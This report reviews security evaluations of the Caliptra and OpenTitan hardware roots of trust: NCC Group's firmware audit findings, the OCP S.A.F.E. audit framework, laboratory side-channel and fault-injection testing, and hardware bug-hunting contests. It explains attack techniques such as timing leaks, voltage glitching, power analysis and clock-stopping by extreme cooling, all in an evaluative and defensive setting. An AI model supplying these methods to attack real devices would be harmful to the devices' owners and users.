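The other high-rated finding was a flaw that let one program disrupt another's attestation. The DPE keeps a tree of records called contexts, each representing some measured software. A context's key depends on its own measurement and those of all its ancestors. A setting on each context also determines whether certain internal information about the device goes into the key.

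When a program added a child to the tree, the code copied the child's setting to its parent. This could change the keys of the parent's other children. Suppose program A requests a certificate for its key, and program B then adds a child with the setting switched on to the same parent. When A later signs a challenge from a remote verifier, the DPE derives a different key for A, so the signature does not match the certificate and the verifier rejects it. In this example the attacker makes a genuine attestation fail but does not forge one. The developers fixed the flaw by deleting the two lines that copied the settings.

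One medium-rated DPE finding was a timing leak. To use a context, a program has to supply the context's handle, a secret 16-byte value. If an attacker had to guess the whole value at once, there would be 256¹⁶ possibilities, or about 3 × 10³⁸. But the comparison time depended on how much of the guess was right, so in the ideal case an attacker could find the handle one byte at a time, in at most 256 × 16 = 4,096 attempts. The damage was limited because Caliptra also checks which part of the chip a command comes from. The fix was a comparison that always takes the same time.

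#### A repeated check that came too soon

Caliptra's ROM protects some security decisions from fault injection by making them twice. It reads a value and compares it with the expected one, then repeats both steps. A random delay between the two checks should prevent an attacker from timing a second glitch.

The developers had put the delay inside a function, but a processor computes a function's inputs before it enters the function. The second read and the main comparison were among those inputs, so both happened before the delay. The reviewers confirmed this in the compiled machine code, where the second read came a fixed number of clock cycles after the first. An attacker who could glitch the first check could therefore glitch the second in the same way. The developers removed the function call and added another delay and comparison.

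The reviewers also found gaps in a second defense, which detects when a glitch has made the processor skip a function. It protected only functions in the ROM that a developer had marked by hand. Nobody had marked the function that decides whether to check for old firmware, so a glitch there might have let an attacker bypass the version check. The reviewers ran out of time to look for every such omission. After they delivered a first draft, Google proposed protections for other critical functions. The reviewers called this work "whack-a-mole" and recommended hardware defenses, such as voltage sensors, for a later version.

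#### Memory errors in Rust and in C

The reviewers found only one memory-corruption flaw in the firmware, and they rated it low. A log had room for 1,024 bytes, but the code checked only where a new entry began. A 60-byte entry that began at byte 1,020 would pass the check and overwrite 56 bytes of the adjacent log.

Kisliakov and colleagues give much of the credit to Rust, which normally prevents such errors or stops the program when they occur. But programmers can bypass some of Rust's protections in blocks marked "unsafe", and the log flaw was in one of these. Caliptra's firmware contained hundreds, too many to review in 30 days. The reviewers prioritized blocks that outside input could reach, and found that most used fixed or tightly limited values.

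An earlier audit, of the open hardware project CrypTech, had a worse result. CrypTech is a hardware security module, a device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them on behalf of other computers. In September 2018, eight testers from the German company Cure53 and the Austrian company Trustworks spent 32 days on its firmware, cryptography and hardware design. *Audit-Report CrypTech/DiamondKey 09.2018* (Heiderich, Wege and colleagues, 2018) lists nine findings: three critical, two high and four low. All five critical and high findings were in C code, and four were memory errors. In one case, an attacker could send a negative length and potentially write to any address in memory. The testers confirmed few of these flaws on a running device because they chose to cover more code instead. They found no exploitable flaw in the hardware description and praised the cryptographic design, but they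 did not attempt physical attacks on the circuit board. The contrast with Caliptra fits the argument for Rust, although CrypTech was still at an alpha stage and the two teams used different severity scales.

### The retest and what the review left open

NCC Group checked the developers' fixes in the week of 9 October 2023 and found a badly placed delay that it had missed during the original 30 days of work. By 13 October, it listed 25 findings as fixed and one as "Risk Accepted".

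The exception concerned the DPE's handles. The draft standard requires that a program receive a new handle after each use, but Caliptra keeps the old one valid if a command fails. The developers replied that an error message has no room for a new handle, so invalidating the old one would leave the program without access to its context. They documented the behavior instead of changing the code. The report's summary still lists this finding as correctly fixed.

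The reviewers raised some of their larger concerns as recommendations, so these do not appear among the 26 findings. Caliptra 0.9 relied on the surrounding chip to load its firmware and had no reliable way to measure the code that did the loading, so the reviewers argued that the loader, not Caliptra, was the true starting point for measurement. They also warned that a malicious chip could trigger a partial reset, which leaves some memory intact, during an update, and asked the developers to define what should happen then. A public report of the reset problem was already open and had seen little progress.

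The review applies to the firmware version tagged on 31 August 2023. It is strong evidence of the flaws it describes but weaker evidence that few others remained, because two people could not read everything in 30 person-days and a founding company chose the questions. The reviewers also had to use an outdated edition of the DPE standard, since the current draft was available only to members of the Trusted Computing Group, which writes the standard.

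Publishing the report addresses part of this criticism. The reviewers wrote down all of these limits, so an outsider can start with what they did not reach, such as the remaining unsafe blocks. The report lists the exact code versions and links nearly every finding to the change that fixed it, so a programmer can check whether the fix works without relying on NCC Group. But publication does not make the review any deeper, and a reader who sees that the reviewers examined the firmware-loading code still cannot know what they overlooked there.

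### The S.A.F.E. program

NCC Group carried out the review under the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) program, which the Open Compute Project launched in 2023. Data-center operators were already commissioning audits of the firmware in their equipment, but Dark Reading's *OCP Launches SAFE to Standardize Firmware Audits* reported that only some customers saw the results. S.A.F.E. is meant to give a vendor one review that many customers will accept.

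Under the Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023), the device vendor chooses a reviewer from an approved list, either on its own initiative or because a customer has asked for a review. The vendor also negotiates the scope and the contract, but the framework does not specify who pays. For Caliptra, which has no single vendor, Microsoft took on the vendor's role.

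A technical committee approves the reviewers. It gives most weight to their sample reports, which should show that they can find vulnerabilities and can also justify concluding that one is unlikely to exist. The first approval is probationary and lasts a year, and later ones last one to three years. The committee can suspend a reviewer for serious mistakes, such as endorsing firmware with built-in passwords. A reviewer may not be controlled by a company it audits or have ties to a firm that sells exploits.

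These rules reduce the risk of a biased review, but the vendor still selects the firm that will judge its product. The framework's contributors also include the Microsoft and Google employees for whom NCC Group prepared the Caliptra report, as well as one of the report's authors. This overlap is understandable in a specialized field, and the Caliptra reviewers did report serious flaws, but it gives buyers reason to want to see the evidence behind a reviewer's conclusions.

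A review can have one of three scopes, each of which adds harder attacks to the one before:

- Scope 1 covers the code and architecture, including secure boot, the handling of keys, leftover debugging features and outdated libraries.
- Scope 2 adds the boundaries between parts of the device that should not fully trust each other.
- Scope 3 adds physical attacks, such as glitches and side channels.

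One product can need more than one scope. In the Open Compute Project's example, a processor's root of trust gets a scope 3 review because it holds a long-term private key, while the cores that run applications get scope 2. According to *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025), scope 3 can combine reading code with hands-on tests. A buyer therefore cannot tell from a scope 3 label alone how much laboratory work took place.

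#### No pass or fail

A completed S.A.F.E. review shows only that an approved firm examined a device's firmware in a standard way, and it does not pass or fail the device. The program's marketing suggests more. On its page for vendors, the Open Compute Project promises to list a reviewed device as an "approved product" and to provide a logo, and Microsoft describes the reviewer's signed statement as attesting to the component's quality.

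Since January 2026, a companion document called S.O.L.I.D. (Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices) has supplied the missing requirements. *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, a Semiconductor Engineering article that promotes a commercial review service, gives two examples: firmware must be protected against rollback to older versions, and a root of trust must resist fault injection and side-channel attacks. Caliptra is the preferred root of trust. Vendors declare whether they comply, and S.A.F.E. reviewers check the declarations, according to *Open Compute Project*, a page by Tetrel, one of the approved firms. If a device misses a requirement, the reviewer records whether the device is still secure.

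### What a short-form report contains

Each review produces two reports. The vendor receives a detailed report, usually under a nondisclosure agreement. To claim S.A.F.E. endorsement, the vendor must also publish a machine-readable short-form report that the reviewer has cryptographically signed. The table shows what the Open Compute Project expects in each.

| Information | Public short form | Detailed report |
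|---|---|---|
| Vendor, device and firmware version | Yes | Yes |
| Hash of the reviewed firmware | Yes | Not specified |
| Scope of the review | Summary | Yes |
| Vulnerabilities | Severity score and brief summary of each | Full description, with steps to reproduce it where available |
| Suggested fixes | No | Yes |
| Person-days spent and methods used | No | Yes |
| Gaps in coverage | No | Yes |
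| Critique of the threat model | No | Yes |

The hash links the report to one firmware image. A buyer can compute the hash of the firmware on a device and compare it with the one in the report. If they differ, the report covers a different image. The signature shows that the reviewer issued the report and that nobody has altered it since.

Vendors keep the detailed report private mainly to protect their designs. Most data-center firmware is proprietary, and a full report may quote its source code and explain how to attack it. The program aims in part to overcome vendors' objections to sharing code with independent testers, and IOActive's *Introduction & Importance of OCP S.A.F.E*, a reviewer's brochure, assures clients that an assessment will not expose their technology. This reason hardly applied to Caliptra, whose source code was already public. NCC Group published both its full report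 and a short form.

The difference matters because a short form can leave out flaws that the vendor has already fixed. The framework calls for a list of all vulnerabilities, but Kondziela and colleagues describe a report that has "no issues to report" once the vendor has fixed everything. The article in Semiconductor Engineering recommends an early review so that the vendor can fix problems and publish a "minimal, clean" short form. A buyer who sees an empty list can't tell whether the reviewers found no flaws or the vendor fixed the ones they found. The known flaws are gone either way, but the number found would help the buyer judge how many might remain. A short form also doesn't show how long the reviewers spent on the code.

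The vendor can also keep a finding out of the public report while it prepares a fix, typically for up to 90 days, or hold back the whole report. It does not have to publish reviews done during development. The reviewer, in turn, can refuse to issue a short form if the vendor has not supplied enough information for a thorough review.

### Later versions and products that contain Caliptra

NCC Group's 2023 review of Caliptra does not cover the code added since then. Version 2.0, released in April 2025, added circuits for signatures that should withstand quantum computers and an optional subsystem with its own microcontroller. Version 2.1 followed in September 2025. OSV, a public vulnerability database, lists a 2026 flaw in the 2.1 ROM, *CVE-2026-11835*, that again allowed firmware to change after it was checked and before it was loaded.

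Under the program, vendors are supposed to have every production version of their firmware reviewed. In slides from 2025, CHIPS Alliance describes Caliptra's RTL, ROM and firmware as S.A.F.E. audited, which goes beyond the scope of the 2023 review. The slides do not include the reviewers' names, the versions or the findings, so they are much weaker evidence than the NCC Group report. IOActive mentioned ongoing work on Caliptra in its August 2025 brochure but gave no results either. The brochure links to a 2023 threat-modeling report for the SK hynix PE9x10 as an example of a published product report. That report predates Caliptra 1.0, so a buyer cannot learn from it how a finished product uses Caliptra.

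#### The trademark audit

A review of Caliptra's shared code cannot show whether a company has built it into a chip correctly, so the project uses its trademark to encourage a separate check. *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*, a webinar announcement from the testing company Keysight, explains that a product must complete a trademark audit before its maker can claim to use Caliptra. Many makers combine this audit with a S.A.F.E. review. Approved reviewers such as Tetrel perform the audits, and a committee of Caliptra's four founding companies decides on trademark licensing.

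CHIPS Alliance publishes the audit process and checklist, so outsiders can see the requirements for a product. For example, the certificates that establish a device's identity must follow specified formats and cryptographic standards, according to a product brief from Thales, which sells equipment for protecting the certificates' keys. The manufacturer issues these certificates, so a reviewer could not check them by reading Caliptra's public code.

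A company needs an audit to use the Caliptra trademark, but the Apache license allows it to build Caliptra into a chip without one. The incentive to get an audit therefore depends on customers asking for Caliptra by name, which the preference in S.O.L.I.D. makes more likely.

#### OpenTitan

lowRISC owns the OpenTitan trademark and restricts it to the project's members. OpenTitan agrees and verifies the conditions with each of them individually, and it plans to publish general guidance as more companies make chips. For now, an outsider has no common checklist against which to compare products that carry the name.

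It is unclear whether anyone has published a commissioned review of OpenTitan's code comparable to NCC Group's review of Caliptra. Fraunhofer AISEC independently evaluated a physical chip, which is a different kind of test. OpenTitan's published test results come from the project's own engineers and partners, whereas Caliptra's firmware has a detailed public critique by people who did not write the code.

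## Laboratory attacks on the chips

A chip can follow its specification exactly and still reveal its keys through its power use. Fraunhofer IIS's *Transparent, customizable, post-quantum secure, and CRA-compliant*, which describes another security chip, states that only laboratory tests can determine whether open hardware withstands physical attacks.

The factory does not build the RTL directly. Synthesis software first turns it into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them, and looks for the smallest or fastest circuit with the same outputs. Protections against physical attack usually rely on redundancy, such as a duplicate circuit or extra random numbers. These do not change the outputs when nobody is attacking the chip, so the software may remove them. The closed analog circuits and the physical layout also affect how much information a chip leaks and how it reacts to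 a disturbance. Engineers can model some of this before manufacture, but *Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification* (2026) describes such models as approximations for finding high-risk structures.

### How an attacker reads a key from power use

A chip's power use depends slightly on the data it is processing. To recover an AES key, an attacker records the power use during thousands of encryptions with known inputs. The attacker then guesses one byte of the key, uses the guess to predict a value inside the calculation for each input, and checks whether the predictions match the variations in power. The correct guess should match best. As with the timing leak in Caliptra's handles, the attacker can find the secret one byte at a time.

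Masking makes side-channel attacks harder. To process a secret bit *s*, the chip generates a random bit *r* and works separately on *r* and on *s* XOR *r*, which is 1 only if the two bits differ. Each of these shares is random by itself, so an attacker has to combine information about both.

### The leakage t-test

Trying every known attack on a chip takes a long time and a lot of skill, so testers often start by checking whether the chip's power use depends on the data at all. *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation* (Goodwill, Jun and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to check this for AES in about six hours. The tester places a resistor in the chip's power supply line and records the voltage across it with an oscilloscope. Each recording, called a trace, covers one encryption.

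In a common version, which George Mason University's *T-test Leakage Assessment* describes, some traces use one fixed input and the others use random inputs. The tester mixes the two kinds together during recording, so that a gradual change in temperature does not look like leakage. For each moment in the trace, the tester then calculates Welch's *t*:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here x̄ is the average voltage in each group, s is the standard deviation and n is the number of traces. The usual limit is 4.5 in either direction, as in *Efficient side channel testing for public key algorithms* (2015).

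Suppose the averages at one moment are 50.0 and 50.1 millivolts, and both groups have a standard deviation of 2 millivolts. With 10,000 traces in each group, the size of *t* is 0.1 / √(4/10,000 + 4/10,000), or about 3.5, and the chip passes. With 40,000 traces per group, it is about 7.1 and the same chip fails. *t* would reach the limit at 16,200 traces per group. A pass therefore means little unless the tester also reports the number of traces.

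Without leakage, the probability that *t* falls beyond ±4.5 at any one moment is about 7 in a million, but a trace contains thousands of moments. With 10,000 independent moments, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 7%. Goodwill and colleagues therefore require two separate experiments, and the chip fails only if *t* crosses the limit at the same moment and in the same direction in both.

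In *How (not) to Use Welch's T-test in Side-Channel Security Evaluations*, Standaert (2017) warns that the test can produce false positives and false negatives, and that some people treat a pass as proof of safety without defining what "safe" means. A chip may fail because it leaks something that doesn't help an attacker find the key. A masked chip may pass because its averages match, although an attacker could still learn the key by combining measurements of several shares. Testers can look for such leakage by processing the traces before running the test.

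### How a fault-injection test works

Testers measure a chip's resistance to faults by making it repeat a sensitive operation, such as a comparison that decides whether to run some code. They disturb each run with a voltage glitch, an electromagnetic pulse or a laser, and vary the timing, strength and position. Most attempts have no effect, crash the chip or set off an alert. An attempt is dangerous if it produces a wrong result without an alert.

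Fault testing has no general pass mark like the 4.5 used for leakage. A thousand laser pulses may fail because the chip is well protected or because the testers missed the right spot by a few micrometers. A useful report therefore includes the equipment, settings and number of attempts, as well as any successful attacks.

### Fraunhofer AISEC's evaluation of OpenTitan

The best-known laboratory work on an open root of trust is an evaluation by the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC with design teams from Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton. The institute attacked engineering samples and production chips to test the design against strong attackers before it was used in Chromebooks and servers.

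Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes an attacker who has physical possession of the chip and advanced equipment for side-channel and fault attacks. The testers worked in stages, which included tests of the public-key accelerator, the memory, the Ibex processor and the other cryptographic accelerators. They examined whether an attacker could extract keys from leakage or change a program's behavior with faults.

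The testers removed material with chemicals and precision milling to expose the silicon. They located the security-critical parts of the chip with optical methods, such as detecting the faint light that working circuits emit. The laboratory had several set-ups for measuring side channels and for injecting faults with lasers and electromagnetic pulses. lowRISC supplied special test firmware and expertise on the chip.

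According to lowRISC (2026), the evaluation led to "several hardening measures" and better test tools, which it expects to benefit future tape-outs and deployments. Neither lowRISC nor Fraunhofer AISEC lists the measures in its account, so readers can't tell which changes are in the chips now in Chromebooks and which will come only in a later version.

Fraunhofer AISEC has made the general method public, but few of the results:

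| Published | Not included in the public accounts |
|---|---|
| The assumed attacker | Which attacks succeeded or failed |
| The parts of the chip tested | The number of traces and fault attempts |
| The types of equipment | Measurements, such as *t* values |
| An open catalog of tests | Equipment settings for each result |
| That hardening followed | The individual flaws and fixes |

Fraunhofer AISEC says outsiders can reproduce the results because the design and test tools are open. They can repeat many of the experiments, but they cannot check whether their results match because the institute has not published its figures. NCC Group's report on Caliptra, by contrast, describes each flaw and links nearly all of them to a fix. Fraunhofer AISEC's account is good evidence that skilled people attacked the real chip, but it reveals little about how well the chip resisted.

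On 9 June 2026, lowRISC announced that Fraunhofer AISEC had joined OpenTitan as a security testing partner. The institute will examine designs before and after tape-out, including early hardware for cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers.

### lowRISC's physical testing framework

On 23 April 2026, lowRISC published *OpenTitan's Physical Security Testing Framework*, an article about the tools that it and its partners use for physical security tests. The article describes more than 230 tests and two main pieces of software. The first, ot-sca, runs on the laboratory computer and controls the equipment, chooses the inputs and analyzes the results. The second is test firmware that runs on the chip or FPGA.

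In each test, the firmware receives its settings and puts the device into a known state. Just as the sensitive operation begins, it changes the voltage on one pin, which signals the equipment to start recording or to inject a fault. The firmware then checks for alerts and corrupted registers, and sends the result to the computer. The test is harsher than an attack on a finished product because a real attacker would not normally have such a precise timing signal.

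Some tests isolate a small part of the design. One checks whether a fault can make the processor take the wrong branch in a program. Other tests attack the complete cryptographic software that products are meant to use.

Automated checks run the framework on FPGAs whenever a developer proposes a change to OpenTitan's code. They compare the firmware's responses with expected values, which confirms that the test tools still work but not that the chip resists an attack.

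An outsider's needs depend on the test:

| Test | What an outsider needs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage from the published logic | A suitable FPGA board and a power-measurement tool or oscilloscope | An FPGA leaks differently from the finished chip |
| Simulated faults in cryptographic software | An FPGA board with debugging enabled | The test models effects such as a skipped instruction, without a physical disturbance |
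| Leakage from a real chip | A chip that accepts the test firmware, and measuring equipment | The chips are not on open sale |
| Faults in a real chip | The same kind of chip and a glitching tool, pulse generator or laser | Results depend heavily on skill and equipment |

For less expensive work, the framework supports the ChipWhisperer Husky, which measures power and produces voltage glitches, and the ChipShouter, which produces electromagnetic pulses. Testers can add drivers for other equipment.

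Getting a chip that will run the firmware may be harder than getting the equipment. The build instructions in OpenTitan's *Penetration Testing Framework* give an example of signing a chip's firmware with a key held in a cloud service. Someone without that key would presumably need a chip that accepts their own signature, or help from a project member. Buying a Chromebook and removing its security chip would not be enough to run most of these tests.

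In *OpenTitan's Pre-Silicon Security Simulation and Verification*, lowRISC's engineers explain that they don't inject physical faults into FPGAs because the effects do not translate reliably to the final chip. Small differences in how the design is loaded onto the FPGA can also change leakage measurements.

### Searching for weak circuits before manufacture

OpenTitan's developers also search for physical weaknesses before tape-out. *SYNFI* (Nasahl, Osorio and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that checks the netlist after synthesis, a step that can weaken the protections. The researchers came from Google, lowRISC and Graz University of Technology.

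SYNFI makes two copies of part of a circuit and introduces a fault into one, for example by inverting a gate's output. It turns both copies into a logical formula, and a solver searches for a case in which their outputs differ and no alert occurs. The tool can repeat this for every gate, or for every combination of two or three gates.

The researchers found serious weaknesses in the AES block, which at that time had little protection against faults. AES encrypts data in a fixed number of rounds, and a single fault could alter the round counter and stop the process early, making the encryption much easier to break. A single fault could also switch on the signal that marks the output as ready, letting software read unfinished data.

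| Part of the AES block | Before the changes | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Round counter | One fault could change the count, and two could set a chosen value | One fault could not change the tested count without an alert, but 0.13% of two-fault combinations could |
| Output-ready signal | 84% of single faults in the circuit could switch it on | Changing the encoded signal took three faults |
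| Control-state register | One flipped bit could cause the block to skip a step | Skipping a step took three flipped bits |

The researchers added protections to OpenTitan before the production tape-out and tested the design again. Three copies of the AES control circuit compare their results, and important signals and states use values that differ in several bits. In the most demanding test, SYNFI tested about 35 million combinations of three faults in 38 hours, and 0.02% of them succeeded without triggering an alert. The protections increased the control logic from about 211 to 909 gate equivalents, a standard measure of circuit size.

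SYNFI also tested OpenTitan's life cycle controller, which can put a chip into a repair state with debugging enabled. The existing protections stopped attacks with one or two faults from reaching the repair state through the critical routes the researchers examined, so the researchers did not need to redesign the controller.

These results apply to particular circuits and operating states. SYNFI doesn't measure how easily a real laser could cause three useful faults at once. The results also may not apply to every chip built from the same source, because an integrator using different synthesis settings could weaken a protection without changing any of the public RTL. In one experiment, aggressive optimization in Yosys, an open synthesis program, changed the state values so that skipping a step took two faults instead of three.

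Later work has covered more of the chip. According to lowRISC, a method published in 2024 revealed a flaw in the paired processor cores that check each other for errors, and the developers fixed it before tape-out. By June 2026, lowRISC had built a simulator that can run the same fault experiments as the laboratory framework. The SYNFI code is public, but some of the newer fault tools are available only to paying OpenTitan members at the Silver level or above.

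### Checking the masks

The ordinary AES tests described earlier cannot show whether masking hides the key. Since 2020, OpenTitan's developers have used CocoAlma and its predecessor, tools from Graz University of Technology, to check this mathematically. CocoAlma checks whether the shares of a secret can combine in the circuit, even through the brief wrong values produced while signals settle. It identifies where and in which clock cycle any problem occurs. lowRISC reports that its partners' later tests on real chips supported the method, but gives no measurements.

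CocoAlma cannot check whether the circuit that produces the masks is good enough. In 2023, researchers helped lowRISC examine this with PROLEAD, a tool that simulates the circuit with fixed and random inputs and compares the values on its wires. The masked AES block passed, but the researchers noticed a possible weakness in the design of its random-number generator. lowRISC replaced the generator before the first production tape-out.

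lowRISC does not describe the weakness in detail. Cassiers, Masure and colleagues, in *Randomness Generation for Secure Hardware Masking*, explain a general problem with linear feedback shift registers, simple circuits that produce a random-looking series of bits. Some of these bits are exact combinations of others. If one mask equals the XOR of two others, combining the three masked values removes the randomness:

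(a XOR r₁) XOR (b XOR r₂) XOR (c XOR r₁ XOR r₂) = a XOR b XOR c

An attacker could then learn something about the secrets *a*, *b* and *c* without knowing the masks. Cassiers and colleagues recommend stronger generators such as Trivium, which lowRISC based the replacement on.

Trivium can itself leak. *Side-Channel Linearization Attack on Unrolled Trivium Hardware*, by Kobayashi, Ueno and colleagues, describes an attack on circuits that calculate several Trivium steps at once. The attack may not work on OpenTitan's mask generator, because an attacker cannot see the generator's output directly. Formal checking has also expanded to software. A program can leak by bringing shares together inside the processor even if the AES block is secure, so *aLEAKator* (2025) tests masked programs on five processors, including Ibex.

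### An attack that stops the clock

A mask normally changes so quickly that an attacker can't read both shares with a slow instrument. If the attacker stops the chip's clock, the shares stay in place for as long as the attacker needs. Some chips therefore erase their secrets when a sensor detects that the clock has stopped.

Khojasteh Dana, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Chypothermia*, defeated such a sensor with liquid nitrogen, at about −196 °C. The cold disabled the clock generators and sensors on the chips they tested, while the digital circuits kept their data. They devised a second attack for chips that detect extreme cold. They cooled the chip less, to a temperature above −40 °C, which slowed the clock sensor, and then cut the supply voltage before the chip could react.

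The researchers tested the idea on OpenTitan by putting a reduced version of the design on an FPGA and adding a clock sensor from earlier research. They stopped the clock of the masked encryption block without causing the block to erase its secrets. In their threat model, an attacker can then read the registers, for instance with a laser microscope, which laboratories rent out for a few hundred dollars an hour.

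The experiment shows that good masking and a correct alert system may fail if an attacker can disable the analog part. It does not show that the OpenTitan chip in a Chromebook has this flaw, because the production chip has different clock and sensor circuits. The researchers propose a sensor that heats itself to stay within its normal temperature range.

### How independent the testers are

Fraunhofer AISEC has its own interest in OpenTitan and works closely with the teams that designed the Nuvoton chip, although it did not design the chip itself. Heyszl, who has led the institute's hardware security department, described work there to turn OpenTitan into a different kind of security chip. Seelos-Zankl (2023), in *Trusted Electronics*, presented additions to OpenTitan for post-quantum signatures. The institute is now also a formal OpenTitan partner, which makes it less independent than a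 tester with no connection to the project, though it is still more independent than lowRISC's own laboratory.

The chip's designers can explain to testers which circuits matter, provide firmware that isolates them and correct a flaw before production. Without this help, a tester might spend weeks finding the right part of the chip. But the designers can also influence which parts the testers examine and what they publish. Outsiders would have less reason to worry about this if the public account included both failed and successful attacks, with enough data to repeat them.

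The open framework is a partial remedy, although lowRISC has a commercial connection to some of the equipment the framework uses. According to lowRISC's *Newsroom*, it bought NewAE Technology, which makes the ChipWhisperer tools, in 2022. The software also supports other oscilloscopes and custom equipment, which reduces the problem.

The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI is evaluating formal methods as part of its analysis of OpenTitan, according to CEA-List's *Analyzing robustness of secure systems against fault injection attacks in processor microarchitecture*. Researchers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Ruhr University Bochum developed the cooling attack and published their methods and a possible defense. But they used an FPGA, so their work cannot replace an independent test of the production chip.

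### Certification

No OpenTitan chip appears to have received a security certificate yet. In September 2026, Antmicro's *Nuvoton NPCR1 OpenTitan based secure MCU in Renode* (2026) described certification of Nuvoton's production part, the NPCR1, as a target. Nuvoton is seeking two kinds:

- **FIPS 140-3** is the North American standard for cryptographic products. The target is level 1 overall, the lowest of four, with level 3 for physical security.
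- **Common Criteria** is an international system in which a laboratory checks a product against stated requirements. The target is a set of requirements for security chips known as PP-0084.

The Common Criteria target is more relevant to laboratory attacks. OpenTitan is aiming for AVA_VAN.5, the highest level of vulnerability analysis. lowRISC's *OpenTitan Big Number (OTBN) Accelerator Hardware Extensions for Post-Quantum Cryptography* explains that, under the requirements OpenTitan has chosen, a chip must resist attackers with "High attack potential", a rating based on factors such as the attacker's skill, time and equipment.

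Public records are consistent with there being no FIPS certificate, but they do not completely rule out a pending application. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) lists products under review on 7 September. None of the 185 visible entries is named OpenTitan or NPCR1, but 16 more are hidden.

Two other certificates are easy to confuse with one for OpenTitan. Fraunhofer AISEC's laboratory has a Common Criteria certificate at EAL7, the highest assurance level, but it covers the laboratory site, not the chips tested there. Nuvoton holds a 2026 certificate under the European Union's version of Common Criteria, but ENISA's *NPCT7xx TPM2.0 rev 1.59* (2026) lists it for a different Nuvoton security chip.

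## Academic bug hunts and hacking competitions

Attacking a finished chip takes a laboratory, but anyone with a computer can search the published RTL for mistakes. Academic researchers usually do so to test a new search method, not to improve OpenTitan or Caliptra. Many of the bugs in their papers were therefore added to a copy of the design for testing and were never in the real one.

### Why researchers use open designs

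Chip companies rarely show their designs to outsiders, so researchers long had to test their methods on small or artificial circuits. OpenTitan is large and realistic, and its license lets anyone modify and share the code. The repository also contains material that researchers would otherwise have to write. *Reusing Verification Assertions as Security Checkers for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022), for example, used 108 existing assertions from 35 OpenTitan hardware blocks to test whether ordinary verification rules can also reveal malicious circuits.

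Papers in this field report three very different results as bugs:

- **Planted bugs** are ones that somebody has deliberately added to a copy of the design. Because a full list exists, researchers can calculate recall, the share of the bugs that a method found.
- **Native bugs** are mistakes in the project's own code. Nobody knows how many there are, so recall is impossible to calculate. The best confirmation is that the maintainers accept the report and change the code.
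- **Unconfirmed warnings** are reports that only the researchers have judged. They can calculate precision, the share of reports that are correct, but the figure depends on their own judgment.

If a paper reports 40 bugs in an OpenTitan design, these could be planted bugs that researchers found, warnings they collected or bugs that were fixed because of their work, and only the fixes would make OpenTitan safer.

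### How the contests work

Most planted bugs in OpenTitan come from HackTheSilicon, a series of contests named Hack@DAC, Hack@DATE and Hack@CHES after the conferences that host them. Rostami, Singh and colleagues help organize the series with Intel and the design-software company Synopsys. Their paper *AttackonCTF* (2026) reports 15 contests and more than 1,600 participants since 2018.

The organizers add bugs to a public design, modeling them on flaws in real products. They draw on advice from industry and on the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalog of weakness types. Each team receives the altered RTL and Synopsys's commercial tools. For every bug it finds, the team submits a report that locates the faulty code, explains the security impact and includes a working exploit. Academic and industry experts judge the reports. The three contests held in 2025 all used OpenTitan,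 with 50 different planted bugs across 26 hardware modules.

Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) describe in *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* how they searched altered OpenTitan designs for bugs at Hack@DAC in 2024 and 2025 and at Hack@CHES in 2025. They first ran OpenTitan's own tests, since a failure might point to altered code, and then used several other methods.

| Method | How it works | A planted bug it found |
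|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Runs OpenTitan's existing tests | Debug functions stayed on in the chip's production state |
| Formal property checking | Tries to prove a rule for every permitted input | Software could read the secret key of the HMAC block, which computes keyed hashes |
| Information-flow checking | Traces whether a secret can reach a forbidden place | Shares of the AES key could reach a register that software reads |
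| Linting | Searches the code for suspicious patterns without running it | The power manager skipped a check of the boot ROM's integrity under a test condition |
| Language model | GPT-4o reads part of the code with descriptions of likely weaknesses | A fixed setting made it possible to disable AES masking |
| Fuzzing | Generates inputs and changes them to reach new parts of the circuit | A health test for the random-number source could not signal a failure |

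Different methods sometimes found the same bug. For example, formal checking, linting and the language model all exposed a mistake in the HMAC block's command for erasing its secrets. In the altered design, this command took effect when the hardware detected a faulty register access, so a malformed write that the block should have rejected erased the secrets.

Paria and colleagues give examples but do not report how many planted bugs they found or missed, so readers cannot judge from their review how well human teams perform. They sort their findings into seven classes, the largest of which are hardware failing to erase secrets and hardware exposing secrets, but this distribution depends on which bugs the organizers chose to plant. Paria and colleagues also warn that checking modules one at a time can miss bugs that depend on several blocks, or on hardware and firmware together.

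Some planted bugs also look unlike ordinary mistakes. In the KMAC block, another circuit for keyed hashes, one bug added a counter that delayed an error signal until the count passed a threshold. An engineer might connect the wrong signal by accident, but is unlikely to build a counter by accident. A method's score on such bugs may be a better measure of how well it detects sabotage than of how well it detects mistakes.

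#### Fuzzing

A hardware fuzzer runs inputs in simulation, keeps those that reach untested parts of the circuit, and changes them further. Paria and colleagues added a language model to this process. The model received a list of the places the fuzzer had failed to reach and wrote tests, assertions or limits on the inputs to help reach them.

Besides the health-test bug, they give two examples of bugs found with this method: a trigger signal in the serial port that was always on, and a wrong comparison in a block that communicates with the main processor. They don't report how long the fuzzer ran, what share of the bugs it found or how it compared with ordinary random simulation, so its advantage is unproven. As with coverage targets, reaching a faulty circuit does not reveal the fault unless an assertion or model identifies the result as wrong.

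### MARVEL's count of hits and misses

*MARVEL* (Collini, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) gives a full count for one contest design, an altered Earl Grey chip from the Hack@DATE 2025 final. MARVEL is a group of AI agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-5. A supervising agent reads the documentation, works out what each block must protect and assigns searches to six specialized agents. Three of these operate a linter, a formal verification tool and a simulator, respectively. Of the other three, one compares the code with known weakness types, one looks for lines similar to a bug already found, and one looks for unusual lines.

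The researchers ran MARVEL on 12 blocks, which cost about $3 and took 18 to 53 minutes per block. Two of the researchers reviewed all 51 reports it produced and classified 19 as real bugs, 14 as relevant warnings that an attacker could not exploit, and 18 as false.

| Block | Planted bugs | Found | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
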